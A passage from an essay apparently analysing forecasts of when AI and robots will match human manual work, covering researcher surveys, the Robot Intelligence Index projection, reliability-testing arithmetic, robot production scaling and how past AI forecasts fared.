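Other surveys cover every task, including manual ones, so their forecasts give a date by which any gap would have closed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected the same milestone by 2030.

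These dates are uncertain because they vary with how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. When they named years and asked for the chance, the 50% point was 34 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing.

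In an early-2025 essay, Epoch AI expected most valuable work to resist automation for an extended period, but it gave no date. Unlike Karvonen, it expected the gap to separate some desk work from other desk work, as well as from physical work. Its examples of desk work that would resist automation include professional video editing, where an experienced editor has to judge each cut and no program can do so.

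### Extending a three-month trend

The most specific projection about robots comes from Playground, which runs the Robot Intelligence Index. The best language model now finishes 10% of the hardest real-robot tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. Playground projects that if the index keeps rising as fast as it has since September, the best system will finish about 90% of them within a year. If the index follows the slower trend of the past two years, the best system would finish about 25% in that time.

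One way to try to reproduce these figures is to assume that the odds of finishing a task double at a steady rate. A system that finishes one task in ten has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Doubling every five weeks means 52/5 = 10.4 doublings in a year, which would multiply the odds by 2^10.4, or about 1,350. They would reach 150, a completion rate of 99%. Doubling every five months would multiply the odds by 5.3, to 0.59, a completion rate of 37%.

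| Pace of the index | Growth in rating odds over a year | Completion rate if its odds grew equally | Playground's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every five weeks, as since September | 1,350 times | 99% | about 90% |
| Doubling every five months, as over two years | 5.3 times | 37% | about 25% |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 2.4 times | 21% | none |

Playground's figures are lower, as they should be, because the odds of outscoring another model grow much faster than the odds of finishing a task. Suppose one model finishes 10% of tasks and another finishes 20%. The second model's odds of finishing a task are 0.25, a little more than double the first's 0.11. But if each makes 100 attempts, the second will outscore the first about 97% of the time, or odds of more than 30 to 1.

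Playground evidently discounts for this in some way. When the completion rate rises from 10% to 90%, the completion odds grow 81-fold and the rating odds grow 1,350-fold. When it rises from 10% to 25%, the completion odds grow 3-fold and the rating odds 5.3-fold. Both cases fit a rule in which each tenfold gain in rating odds multiplies the completion odds by between four and five. This rule may hold over the range where models have been competing, but the fast projection depends on it holding for a system rated about 1,250 points above today's best, and the whole climb from π0 to GPT-6.2 Astra was 800 points.

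The growth rate is a bigger concern than the conversion. Four successive models held the lead between September and early November, all at odds of roughly 20 to 1 against π0. Then, within eight days, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the odds to 50 to 1 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised them to 104 to 1. Those eight days account for a factor of five in the ninefold growth over three months. The five-week doubling time therefore comes from fitting a smooth curve to two jumps, and a fit made in early November would have shown almost no growth since the first jump.

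Whether more jumps follow depends on what caused these. According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind to be pretrained on first-person video of people and recordings of remotely operated robots. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data. If Vedder is right, part of the gain came from introducing a new kind of data, which a company can do only once, though it can keep adding more of that data.

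If applied last summer, the same method would have badly underestimated progress. The index's odds grew 2.4-fold over the year to August, a pace that implies a rise of about a quarter in the next three months, but they rose more than ninefold. On precision tasks, where Playground had measured no progress all year, the leader's odds rose 21-fold.

Extrapolating a trend also requires a starting score above zero. The benchmark Robots' Last Exam opened to the public on November 28 with ten real workplace scenes, including making milk tea, making coffee and working as a cashier. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects. Multiplying odds of zero by 1,350 still gives zero, so we cannot use the index to forecast when a robot will first make acceptable coffee in that test.

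### Whether AI research can close the gap

The main argument for a short gap is that AI will do the research needed to close it. AI learns work like programming and much of AI research quickly, and Karvonen allows that an automated researcher might solve the physical problems too. Vedder's account of robotics makes this plausible. He calls the field "science rich and data poor" because roboticists can copy the methods that worked for language models but have no equivalent of the web to train on. He expects training in simulators to make up for the missing data, and that is mostly software work. AI already does some of it, as Claude agents made Aggarwal and Welleck's simulated welding and forklift tasks.

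However good the researcher, a new robot hand still has to be machined and assembled, and a seal still wears out at its own speed. Suppose that a skill is *r* years away at today's pace, that a share *h* of this time goes on physical work that AI cannot hurry, and that AI makes the rest *k* times faster. Then

time remaining = *r* × (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

In a hypothetical example, AI is 2 years away from expert-level office work and 12 years away from expert-level manual work, a gap of 10 years. AI would speed up all of the remaining research needed for office work, but only part of the remaining research needed for manual work.

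| Share of the manual side that AI cannot hurry | Gap if research goes 10 times faster | Gap if research goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 40% | 5.3 years | 4.9 years |
| 70% | 8.6 years | 8.4 years |

The share matters much more than the speed. Amodei's prediction requires something like the top row, while Brooks's argument points towards the bottom row. Forecasts that focus on when AI research will be automated, such as the AI Futures Project's, leave out the share.

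Nobody has measured that share, and it probably differs from task to task. It looks small for picking things up and moving them, because the autumn's gains came from connecting new models to existing robot arms. The share can also shrink. For example, a cutting simulator that included clamps and tool wear would replace some physical trials with computation, although somebody would still have to cut metal to check the simulator.

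Reliability testing is harder to speed up. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in *n* attempts, an engineer needs about 3*n* attempts without a failure. For a failure rate of one in 100,000 on a two-hour job, that means 300,000 jobs, which would take ten robots nearly seven years, or 1,000 robots 25 days, running continuously. A company with a large fleet can prove its robots' reliability quickly, but customers are reluctant to buy that many robots without the proof.

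### Building the robots

Expert-level ability would not by itself end Karvonen's window, which concerns jobs, because companies would still have to manufacture the robots, which takes longer than copying software. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI's newest forecast on this subject, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots have learned most manual tasks and estimate how fast factories could supply them, based on comparable industries, plant construction times and the supply of components.

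Darth Sahara (2026), in *Goldman Sachs утроил прогноз по выпуску гуманоидных роботов к 2030 году*, reports that Goldman Sachs tripled its production forecast for 2030 and expects the world to have produced about 6.5 million humanoid robots by 2035. Reaching that total from 15,200 in March 2026 would take roughly one doubling a year. Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work. If each robot ran day and night and replaced three workers, 6.5 million robots would replace about 20 million people, or 1% of two billion workers. If the total kept doubling every year, it would pass a billion robots around 2042.

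Fixed arms or wheeled machines, rather than humanoids, may do much of the work. Forecasters also disagree about where robots will arrive first. Fortune (2026) forecasts robots that unload trucks in 2027 and household humanoids in the 2040s. Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027 but has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". Rene Haas, head of the chip designer Arm, expects robots to automate large sections of factory work within five to ten years.

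Users of the forecasting site Metaculus are more optimistic about household robots. In *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), 23 forecasters estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Reaching that number with household robots alone would require the March 2026 total to double about every seven months. The estimate comes from few forecasters and is hard to reconcile with Goldman's figure.

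A larger group has been moving towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, 112 forecasters estimated the chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Their estimate rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026, before general-purpose models took the lead in robot control. But a robot can meet that description and still learn its tasks badly. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, which forecasts employment in manual jobs up to 2035, the professional forecaster Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because of their energy use, speed, cost and poor dexterity, but he sees almost unlimited potential once they mature.

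### How earlier forecasts fared

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. This partly supports Amodei on the pace of progress, but it does not test his claim that manual and office jobs will disappear at the same time.

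Mathematics produced the largest errors.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues' survey, 2023: AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Even odds by about 2050 | Proof in September 2026 |
| A December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, cited by Todd: the same | About 2054 | Proof in September 2026 |
| Todd: the same | 7% chance by the end of 2027 | Proof in September 2026 |
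| Todd, 2025: score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| The 421 forecasters: score on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof addressed one in September, and the Riemann proof addressed another two months later. Todd wrote in October that formal validation of the September result could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, gave a closer forecast than the researchers did. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040.

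The last row of the table shows that forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. The 421 forecasters had a numerical score, a recent trend and only a year to predict. They came within a point on FrontierMath and were too optimistic on a software test, expecting 88% when the result was 81%. The forecasts that were wrong by decades came from questions where people had to judge how hard a problem was for a machine, and most forecasts about manual trades require that judgment.

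Grace and colleagues' respondents even got the order wrong. They expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years, prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22, and solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems in 27. They also named computer and mathematical occupations more often than any other category as among the last that would be automated. The lag argument would have given a better forecast, at least for mathematics. AI was proving publishable theorems by 2026, three years after the survey, while in February of that year robots could still plug in only the easy cables inside a PC.

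The survey therefore implied that AI would master wiring five years before theorems. If its 2040 date for wiring is kept but the true date for theorems is used, wiring comes 14 years after theorems. This second figure is no more trustworthy than the first, because it still relies on the same people's forecast for wiring. They predicted theorems too late, but their date for wiring could be wrong in either direction.

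Few forecasts about robots have reached their target dates. The same researchers thought folding laundry would probably be feasible within ten years, but within three, robots in laboratories were reliably folding T-shirts, although they had more trouble with jeans. In August 2026, The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* fairly described robots as struggling to untangle cables or chop vegetables. Weeks later, the best general-purpose models had overtaken the specialised ones. The year before had been slow, and taking it as a sign of many slow years to come was the false comfort that Narayanan warned against.

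Playground's projection will be among the first to be tested. By November 2027, the best system should complete about nine in ten of RoboDojo's hardest tasks if progress continues at the autumn's pace, and about a quarter if that pace was a temporary burst.
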